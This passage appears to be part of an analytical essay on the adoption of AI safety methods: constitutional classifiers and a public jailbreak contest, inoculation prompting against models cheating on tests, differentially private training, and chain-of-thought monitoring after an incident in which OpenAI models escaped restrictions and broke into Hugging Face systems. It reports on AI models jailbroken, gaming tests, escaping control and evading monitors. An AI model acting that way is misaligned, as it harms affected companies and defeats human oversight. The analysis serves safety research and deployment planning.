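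The first prototype resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that such a system "might not be practical to deploy". In a test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, an improved version cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. It added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

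Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, considered these costs low enough for practical use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wrote that the same costs had limited the system's "deployment viability". Several researchers worked on both papers, so the assessment more likely changed because relative advantage depends on the alternative than because two groups disagreed. A 23.7 percent overhead is low compared with the prototype's but high compared with the new version's, which is about 1 percent according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

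Much of the saving comes from first screening exchanges with a check that takes little compute. An intermediate version ran a small classifier on every exchange and passed about 10 percent to a larger one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one, so the average exchange took .33 + .10, or .43, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier. The final version replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, so the average exchange takes about .055 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier. The ratio of .43 to .055 is about 8, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report for this step.

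The 23.7 and 1 percent figures are not perfectly comparable because the first is for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that takes more compute to run. But Cunningham and colleagues also compared the two generations of classifiers directly and found that the new system uses 3.5 percent as much compute as the old one. Since 3.5 percent of 23.7 is 0.8, the estimate of about 1 percent is plausible.

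The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87 percent drop Anthropic reports, which compares the original 0.38 percent with the new system's 0.05 percent. The 0.38 percent represents only 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the original sample, and the increase was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a previous-generation system on production traffic, it refused 0.073 percent of requests. Going from 0.073 to 0.050 percent is a drop of 32 percent.

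The evidence that the new version is safer is also fairly weak, and much weaker than the evidence that it costs less. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the previous system and one in 198,000 queries to the new one. If the new system were only as safe as the old one, testers would find an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12 percent of the time.

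The classifiers fit existing work well because Anthropic can add them without changing how it trains Claude. The probe is less portable because it reads the internal activity of one model. A company that rents a model from another developer would probably need that developer to run the probe.

Developers can also try the classifiers before relying on them. Anthropic tested the new version for a month in a *shadow deployment*, which normally means that a system processes real traffic without affecting what users see. Cunningham and colleagues write that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also describe a similar two-stage design at OpenAI, where a filter that uses little compute looks for dangerous topics and sends what it finds to a classifier that uses more.

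Anthropic made the benefit unusually observable by paying people to attack the system. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts over seven days. Four people passed all eight levels, all of them in the last two days, and one of the four found a method that worked on every question. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Such a contest shows outsiders how much effort an attack takes, which they could not learn from a year without incidents, but it also publicizes the system's failures.

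### Inoculation prompting

Suppose a company trains a model on solutions to programming problems, and many of the solutions cheat by containing the answer to the one test they have to pass. The model will learn to cheat. *Inoculation prompting* adds a request for this behaviour to each training problem, such as a line asking for code that works only on the given test. After training, people use the model without the added line. The idea is that the model learns to cheat only when asked.

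*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four settings, mostly with small open models. The unwanted behaviours were cheating on code, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users who are wrong, and writing toxic replies. In each setting, inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour while largely preserving the skill the training was meant to teach. Even when every solution in the training data was a cheat, two of the four instructions tested left the model writing more correct code than before training.

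The method has almost no direct cost because it needs no extra model or better data. Wichers and colleagues also tested it on training data that contains no bad behaviour, as is true of most real data, and found no significant loss of performance. In one of two further tests, though, the model became worse at following instructions.

The method is easy to apply, but its effect is hard to predict. One successful instruction began "Behave as if", and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instructions that make the model misbehave most before training. The correlation between this initial misbehavior and an instruction's effectiveness ranged from .57 to .90 in four tests, but in a fifth the model did not follow any of the instructions and the approach failed. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog warns that the correlation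 may be too noisy for choosing instructions in advance, and reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

Later work found similar problems. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the model rejected harmful requests. If so, a model that starts out well behaved may be harder to inoculate. A separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that inoculated models had still learned the unwanted behaviour, since they rarely showed it by default but could show it under some instructions.

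Inoculation prompting is easy to use but hard to understand, so it has no single level of complexity. An engineer can add the line to a prompt in minutes and still have little idea why one wording works and another does not. The method also has a compatibility problem that its ease of use can hide, because people who work on safety have to request misbehaviour.

Anthropic nevertheless says it already uses the technique when training Claude, as a backstop in case cheating goes undetected, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Trying the method requires only a small training run, although a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Unlike most preventive innovations, it also has a benefit that the developer can measure immediately, because a model that cheats less writes better code.

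### Differentially private training

A language model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them, including personal details. *Differential privacy* limits this risk by making sure that no single training example has much influence on the finished model. The definition dates from 2006. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible results,

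P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*) + δ.

Here ε limits how much one example can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is .1 and δ is close to zero, a result that has a 10 percent probability without your letter in the training data has at most an 11 percent probability with it. Someone who examines the model can therefore learn very little about whether it was trained on your letter.

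Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the model during training and by adding random noise. The noise hides individual examples but also obscures some of what the model could have learned from all of them together, so protecting privacy reduces accuracy.

Google recently tried to reduce this drawback with VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *VaultGemma* (2025) describes how the team trained it with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models. Many developers apply differential privacy only at the end, during fine-tuning. The team warns that this can create a false sense of security because it leaves the much larger pretraining dataset unprotected. They acknowledge that private models are still less useful than non-private ones but argue that developers can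 narrow the gap systematically.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of the gap. It scores models by the percentage of their factual claims that are correct.

| Model | Answers about AI | Answers about science |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (not private) | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| VaultGemma 1B (private) | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B (not private, released in 2019) | 27.7 | 39.1 |

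VaultGemma was about as accurate on science as a model six years older. The accuracy gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be larger or smaller than the loss caused by differential privacy, by an unknown amount, because VaultGemma shares its data with the Gemma 2 models and Gemma 3 belongs to a later generation. To isolate that loss, a researcher would have to train the same model twice on the same data, once with differential privacy and once without.

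Differentially private training fits existing work least well of the four methods, because a developer cannot add it to a finished model and still protect the pretraining data. It is also hard to evaluate through a limited trial. Fine-tuning with differential privacy takes less compute but protects only the fine-tuning data, and a small private model may not show how much accuracy a large one would lose.

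The method has one strength in observability, because its guarantee is mathematical and nobody has to wait for a leak to find out whether it works. But few customers can interpret a value of ε, and the people whose words the method protects may never use the model. The VaultGemma team released the model openly, mainly to encourage research on private AI. This is documented use, but a research release is a much smaller commitment than training a company's main product this way.

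### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, another model checks this reasoning for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around restrictions. OpenAI had used such monitors for some time before July 2026, when its models escaped their restrictions during internal cybersecurity tests. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

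According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors already covered many of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) and a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. They did not cover the tests in which the incident happened.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced much wider monitoring. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, monitoring became compulsory in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a more capable model then unreleased, it became compulsory in every use with tools. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the eventual goal is to monitor all work in which a model is connected to tools.

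OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson as saying that customers will not pay for the monitoring. Monitoring also changes how people work, because a serious alert pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, so part of the alignment tax was delay.

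The 20 percent overhead that OpenAI accepted is close to the 23.7 percent that Anthropic's researchers came to see as an obstacle. The first figure applies to internal research and the second to serving every customer. Still, the size of the overhead does not determine whether a developer will accept it.

### How an incident changed the perceived advantage

The incident made monitoring seem more valuable, which can happen without any change in the method. In the earlier example, the tool costs $1 million a year and stops half of the incidents, and the developer bears a quarter of the $200 million in harm. If the developer puts the annual chance of an incident at 2 percent, it expects the tool to save it $500,000 a year. If an incident leads it to raise that estimate to 10 percent, the expected saving becomes $2.5 million (.10 × .5 × .25 × $200 million), and the tool is worth buying.

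Similarly, the CT scanners in the hospital study became more attractive when regulators restricted them. The change there was mostly in the scanners' prestige, while at OpenAI it was in the apparent risk of going without the method.

OpenAI's case is less clear-cut than the example, because the incident only partly explains why its monitoring expanded. The company gave two reasons for the change, the incident and separate evidence that Astra might have dangerous cybersecurity skills. It also redesigned the monitoring, though the basic method of reading a model's reasoning stayed the same. The monitoring now starts with detectors that use little compute. They read a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

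Poor compatibility is unlikely to explain why the monitors were missing from the tests. OpenAI had deliberately run the tests with fewer safeguards to find out what the models could do. Blocking dangerous actions would have interfered with that measurement, but a monitor that only read the reasoning and alerted staff would not have interfered. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include these tests.

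The incident also made the benefit of monitoring more observable. OpenAI ran its monitors on records of the incident and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Preventive innovations rarely get such a demonstration. However, OpenAI had first used its investigation's findings to improve the monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. It is therefore unsurprising that the monitor detected this incident, and it may still miss the next one.

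Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, says in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that AI models' analyses of what the agents had done were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Fortune took this as a reason to doubt monitoring in general. The criticism probably applies more to explaining a long and complicated episode than to noticing that something is wrong, since a monitor can raise a useful alarm even if it explains the problem poorly. A deeper limitation, which OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged, is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives.

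### What four cases can show

The table compares the methods on their costs and on the attributes that differ most between them.

| Method | Main cost | Change to existing work | Ways to try it | What the developer can observe | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of requests refused | A check around the model, with a probe fitted to that model | Shadow deployment on real traffic | Blocked requests and the results of attacks by testers | Claude |
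| Inoculation prompting | Finding an instruction that works | An extra line in training prompts | A small training run | Less cheating than without the line | Training of Claude |
| Differentially private training | Lower accuracy | A new training run from the start | A small model, or fine-tuning only | A mathematical guarantee | VaultGemma, an open research model |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | About 20% of the computing monitored | Alerts that staff must answer quickly | Monitoring some runs before others | Alerts and replays of past incidents | OpenAI's research and internal use |

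Inoculation, classifiers and monitoring, the three methods that developers use in their main work, leave most of the existing training process in place, while differentially private training requires a developer to start again. The three methods also offer developers benefits soon after adoption. Inoculation can produce better code. Anthropic hoped that classifiers would let it release more capable models under its own safety policy, and OpenAI extended its monitoring as part of its work during its pause in training. Differential privacy mainly benefits people outside the company.

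This fits the evidence on compatibility and relative advantage, but four cases judged with hindsight can only illustrate the theory, not test it. Suppose someone rated each method high or low on five attributes by tossing a coin. A given attribute would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes, and there would be a 28 percent chance that at least one of the five did (1 - (15/16)^5). Someone who already knows which methods succeeded can find a match much more easily, by emphasizing whichever features fit. The evidence is also selective, since companies are more likely to write about the methods they kept than about those they tried and dropped.

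Most importantly, these are mainly cases of companies using methods that their own researchers helped to develop. Anthropic's researchers built the classifiers, so complexity is less of an obstacle for them than for a rival. Rogers wanted to explain how an innovation spreads to people who did not invent it. The only sign of such spread in the four cases is OpenAI's similar two-stage classifier, which OpenAI may have developed independently.

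## Applying the evidence to the design of a safety method

Suppose a company's safety group has to persuade 240 product teams to adopt a method they had no part in inventing. Each team adapts the company's language models for a particular job, such as handling refunds for an airline. Before a team releases a new version, two of its engineers spend an afternoon trying by hand to make the model misbehave.

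The safety group proposes to replace that afternoon with an automated *release test*. The test gives the model 2,000 simulated tasks in which it could do something unsafe, such as deleting records to finish sooner or using a password it found by accident. A second model reads the transcripts and flags the suspicious ones, and an engineer checks those before the release.

Each team's product manager decides whether to use the test, because the computing comes out of the team's budget. An engineer sets the test up and reads the flagged transcripts. The safety group needs to ask both, because a test that looks cheap to the manager can be tedious for the engineer. The correlations from Vagnani and Volpe are a better guide to how the manager will see the test, and the studies of software developers are a better guide to how the engineer will.

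### Ratings before anyone adopts

The group can adapt Moore and Benbasat's questionnaire by comparing the test with the manual check it would replace.

| Attribute | Statement to rate from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) |
|---|---|
| Relative advantage | The release test would find unsafe behaviour more quickly than our manual check. |
| Compatibility | The release test would fit the way my team prepares a release. |
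| Complexity | I would find it hard to tell what a result of the release test means. |
| Trialability | I could run the release test on one model before deciding whether to keep using it. |
| Observability | I could easily show a colleague what the release test had found. |

A real questionnaire would need several statements for each attribute. None of them should be about how many teams already use the test, a flaw in one of Moore and Benbasat's visibility statements.

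Managers and engineers should rate several candidate methods before the company adopts any of them. Besides the release test, the candidates might include a service that hires outside testers and a monitor that checks the model after release. Comparing the ratings helps separate a person's opinion of the release test from a general liking for new tools. For example, a compatibility rating of 5 from an engineer who averages 3 across all the candidates is more encouraging than a 6 from an engineer who averages 6.

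A handful of candidates is too few to show which attribute leads to adoption, but the ratings can still reveal weak points. If a test scores 5.5 for relative advantage and 2.5 for compatibility, finding a better place for it in the release process would probably help more than lowering its price. People should also use a rough prototype before they rate complexity.

### One change for each attribute

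For each attribute, the table lists a weakness of the first version, a change that addresses it, and the best evidence that the change would raise adoption.

| Attribute | First version | Design change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | $3,000 of computing per run | A small model reads the transcripts first, cutting the cost to $1,000 | Pooled correlation |
| Compatibility | Results on a separate website | Results in the tool that teams already use to approve releases | Observed use, before and after a similar change |
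| Complexity | 40 settings | Three settings | Pooled correlation |
| Trialability | A team signs up for a year | A free run on one model | Randomized trial with households; conjecture for AI developers |
| Observability | A report that only one engineer sees | A page showing what the test has caught across the company | Pooled correlation, with mixed results from trials |

A lower running cost reduces the test's alignment tax. But the pooled correlations cover every kind of advantage, so they don't show that a lower cost alone would increase adoption. *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* found that, in four workplaces, how useful people thought a system was depended partly on its relevance to their job, the quality of its output, and how easily they could demonstrate its results.

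Telling managers about the lower cost may not be enough either. In *The effect of marketing messages and payment over time*, Beltramo, Blalock and colleagues (2015) had people bid for fuel-efficient cookstoves at auction. They found no consistent evidence that information about the stoves' attributes raised bids, but letting people pay over time did. The safety group could spread the charge for the test over a year, though a product manager may not be short of cash the way a household is.

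The most useful evidence on compatibility comes from Infer, a Facebook program that checks code for errors without running it. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the Infer team first ran it every night on the company's whole Android codebase. They assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, and the developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each code change while colleagues were reviewing the change, and developers fixed over 70 percent of the issues. Infer's analysis and rate of false alarms were the same in both cases.

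The first batch was small, but chance can't explain the difference. If developers had a 70 percent chance of fixing each of 20 issues, they would fix one or none about once in 60 million tries. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the issues were different. The nightly list covered old code as well as new, while the comments normally covered only errors that the change had just introduced. A developer may find it easier to fix a mistake from this morning than one that a former colleague made three years ago. Facebook's developers gave similar reasons, saying that the comments concerned code they already had in mind and usually reached the right person.

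The release test should therefore deliver its results where a team decides whether to release, and early enough for the team to act on them. The Infer team aimed for 15 to 20 minutes per change, because a later comment could arrive after the discussion. A test with 2,000 tasks may take all night, so it could start automatically the evening before the approval meeting. Facebook also sends some warnings from its security tool, Zoncolan, to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to comment on the code. The release test could likewise send ambiguous transcripts to the safety group, so that product engineers have less to read.

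The case for fewer settings is weaker. It rests on the pooled correlations for complexity, which are inconsistent for organizations, and on the assumption that the test seems complex because of its settings. Engineers may find it harder to interpret a flagged transcript than to choose settings, and removing 37 settings would not help them interpret it.

The best test of trialability concerns an efficient charcoal stove that sold for $7 in Kampala, Uganda. In *What Impedes Efficient Product Adoption* (Levine and Cotterman, 2021), sales teams made each household one of four offers, assigned at random by neighbourhood.

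| Offer | Households | Bought the stove |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale | 570 | 4% |
| Time payments, with a right to return the stove | 389 | 26% |
| Free trial | 539 | 29% |
| Free trial, time payments and a right to return the stove | 355 | 46% |

The sellers would have had to cut the price by about 62 percent to sell as many stoves through ordinary sales as with the full offer. *What Impedes Efficient Adoption of Products*, another article from the project, reports that the full offer also worked outside the city, raising purchases of a wood stove in rural Mbarara from 5 to 57 percent.

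If the groups are the same size, a rise in purchases from 4 to 29 percent corresponds to a correlation of .34 between being offered a free trial and buying the stove. Vagnani and Volpe found a correlation about a third as large, .11, between managers' ratings of trialability and adoption. Households buying stoves differ from managers buying software, but the gap between the two correlations adds to the doubts about what those ratings measure.

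Trialability may not explain all of the free trial's effect, because the trial also let households pay later, out of the money they had saved on charcoal. A household can also see its charcoal last longer, whereas a team that runs the release test once and gets no warnings has learned very little. The free run should therefore include a model with a known fault, such as an old version that the company withdrew after the model deleted a customer's records.

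Observability was a strong predictor in the survey of security tools, but experiments have given mixed results. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and increased their "stars" (similar to likes). They asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of them. The median gain was 19 stars for packages starred only by acquaintances and 69 for those that also received bought stars. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads. In a second experiment, they raised packages' visible download counts from about 20 to 100 and again detected no effect.

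Shen and Sood describe both increases as modest and say that their experiments could have missed small effects. Developers may also discount stars because anybody can buy them. The security survey asked about seeing what a colleague does with a tool, which is different from seeing how many anonymous users have starred it.

Information about people one knows seems to have a larger effect. Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof*, showed 50,000 Facebook users an announcement about security features. When it included the number of their friends who used the features, 37 percent more people went to look at them, and more people adopted them. Among those who looked, however, the adoption rate was no higher than when the announcement did not mention friends. If 10 people in 100 would normally look and two of those would adopt, mentioning friends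 would raise this to about 14 who look and 2.7 who adopt.

A page showing what the release test caught in another team's model might therefore attract attention, and people would then judge the test on its merits. The page could also put teams off using the test if they don't want the whole company to see their model's faults. The safety group could avoid this by leaving out the team's name, though this would make the example less personal.

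### How much adoption could rise

Suppose 30 percent of the teams, or 72 of the 240, would adopt the first version. If adoption is scored as 1 and refusal as 0, the standard deviation is √(.30 × .70), or .46. With a correlation of .39 between perceived advantage and adoption, raising the advantage rating by one standard deviation should raise adoption by .39 × .46, or about 18 percentage points, to 48 percent.

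The joint weight of .24 predicts a gain of only 11 percentage points, to 41 percent. It is the better weight to use when a change makes the test cheaper but doesn't affect its compatibility or complexity.

Both predictions hold only if better ratings cause adoption and the relationship is linear. If half of the correlation reflects managers' enthusiasm, the gain is half as large. The relationship cannot stay linear when adoption is already high, because for a method that 95 percent of teams already use, the same calculation predicts that adoption will rise to 103 percent.

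The maximum expected gain of 18 points also applies only at the average correlation. Over the estimated 80 percent credibility interval for the correlation, .12 to .66, the predicted gain runs from 5.5 to 30 points.

A full standard deviation is a large improvement to expect from one design change. If the managers' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average would have to rise from, say, 4.0 to 5.2. If cutting the cost by two thirds raises the average by only 0.3, the predicted gain in adoption is a quarter as large, between 2.7 and 4.5 percentage points, or about 7 to 11 teams.

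Because the attributes overlap, improving several together would achieve less than their separate correlations suggest. Improving relative advantage, compatibility and complexity by one standard deviation each adds 28 points under the joint weights of .24, .19 and .18. Adding the separate correlations would give 49 points (.39 + .36 + .33, multiplied by .46).

### Adoption and protection

Suppose every team's releases carry the same risk. A method that 80 percent of teams use and that removes 20 percent of the risk from their releases then reduces the company's total risk by 16 percent (.80 × .20). A method that 25 percent use and that removes 70 percent of their risk reduces the total by 17.5 percent. If the teams that adopt the second method instead account for half of the company's risk, it removes 35 percent of the total. If they are cautious teams that account for a tenth, it removes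 7 percent.

The company may be able to use both methods. If the teams that use the stronger method also use the weaker one, and the weaker one removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the two together reduce total risk by 30 percent.

The same arithmetic limits how much protection the safety group should give up for wider adoption. Suppose the full release test removes half of a team's risk. At 30 percent adoption, it reduces the company's total risk by 15 percent. Running 500 tasks instead of 2,000 would cut the cost and might raise adoption to 41 percent. The shorter test would then have to remove at least 37 percent of a team's risk (.15/.41) to protect the company as well as the full one does. Having a small model read the transcripts first, as proposed earlier, is more attractive if it saves money without missing much.

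A method can also protect people much less in use than in the laboratory. In a randomized trial in rural Uganda, reported in *The Effects of Fuel-Efficient Cookstoves on Fuel Use*, Beltramo, Blalock and colleagues found that a fuel-efficient stove reduced both firewood use and particulates in household air by 12 percent. These reductions were smaller than laboratory tests had predicted, and smaller still after the researchers adjusted for people behaving differently when observed. A release test that catches 70 percent of unsafe models in the safety group's own trials may likewise catch far fewer when a hurried engineer reads the transcripts.

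### A pilot that could show the change to be useless

A pilot should record what teams do several months later. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, 107 people had a one-hour introduction to a computer system and then stated their intention to use it. Their intentions had a correlation of .35 with their use 14 weeks later, and so accounted for only 12 percent of the variance in use. Beltramo and colleagues found that bids in their stove auctions also predicted actual purchases poorly. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* used a better outcome measure, recording people's actual use of an e-mail system 15 weeks after asking for their opinions instead of relying on self-reports.

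For the release test, the safety group could give 120 randomly chosen teams the first version and the other 120 a version that puts the results into the approval tool. Using computer logs, it would count a team as an adopter if, in months four to six, the team completed the test and opened the flagged transcripts before most of its releases.

With 120 teams in each group, the pilot would detect a true gain of 18 points about five times in six, but a gain of 11 points less than half the time. To detect an 11-point gain four times in five, it would need nearly 300 teams in each group. A company with twenty teams would have to pool its results with other companies or settle for detecting only very large effects.

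The group should decide in advance what gain in adoption would justify the change, such as 10 percentage points. Suppose 120 teams are offered each version, and 36 adopt the first while 32 adopt the changed one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain then runs from about -15 to 8 points. This excludes 10, so the group should drop the change. If 42 teams adopt the changed version instead, the interval runs from about -7 to 17 points, which includes both 0 and 10, so the pilot is inconclusive.

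Teams that work side by side will talk to each other, so it may be better to randomize whole departments, although this makes the intervals wider. Levine and Cotterman had a similar problem and gave all ten households in a neighbourhood the same offer, to avoid angering anyone who heard of a neighbour's better deal.

The stove trial's four offers are also a good model for testing two changes at once. If the group assigns 60 teams each to the approval tool, a free run, both, or neither, it can compare 120 teams that received each change with 120 that did not, and see whether the two together do better than either alone.

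Finally, the pilot should measure protection. The safety group could occasionally plant a known fault in a version that a team is about to test, block that version from release, and record whether the team finds the fault. The group should also repeat the ratings survey. If the approval tool increases use of the test but leaves the compatibility ratings unchanged, it may have worked for another reason, such as reminding people that the test exists.

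### When the company or the law requires the test

If the company makes the test compulsory, the product manager no longer decides whether to run it, and nearly every team will report running it. The test's attributes may then affect how well teams use it more than whether they use it.

Hospitals offer a precedent in surgical safety checklists, which operating teams go through at set points in an operation. Urbach, Govindarajan and Saskin (2014), in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared patient outcomes before and after the checklists became mandatory in 101 hospitals. Deaths, complications, length of stay and readmissions did not improve, although earlier observational studies had found large benefits.

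Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that the hospitals had used the checklists as fully as they reported. He also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear, and argued that regulation works best once a practice of unquestioned value is already the norm (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). Evidence from elsewhere makes his doubt about compliance plausible. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice, but when Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues sent observers to ten hospitals, they found that teams often fell short (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach write that the frequency and quality of use are often low, which probably limits the protection the checklist gives (*Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, 2022).

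Another possible explanation for the Ontario result is that the earlier studies overestimated how much checklists help, even when teams use them properly. Outcomes alone can't show whether a method is weak or people neglected it. For the release test, the safety group could find out by planting faults and checking whether the test had flagged the ones the engineer missed.

Suppose again that the test removes half of the risk when an engineer reads the flagged transcripts carefully, but only 5 percent when the engineer clicks through them. If 30 percent of teams adopt the test voluntarily and read carefully, the total risk falls by 15 percent. If the company requires the test and the other 70 percent click through, the reduction grows only to 18.5 percent. If 60 percent of teams read carefully and the other 40 percent click through, the reduction is 32 percent.

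The Facebook evidence is especially relevant to a compulsory release test, which needs developers to act on its results. Infer ran automatically in both periods, so developers had no say in whether to run it, but the change in timing and place affected whether they acted on the results.

If a law requires a test before release but does not specify which one, teams could choose a test that finds very little because its running cost is low. Adjustable settings create a similar problem within a single test, because a team that resents the requirement could cut the number of tasks from 2,000 to 20. The safety group therefore has a reason to remove such settings from a compulsory test, even if engineers never found them complicated.
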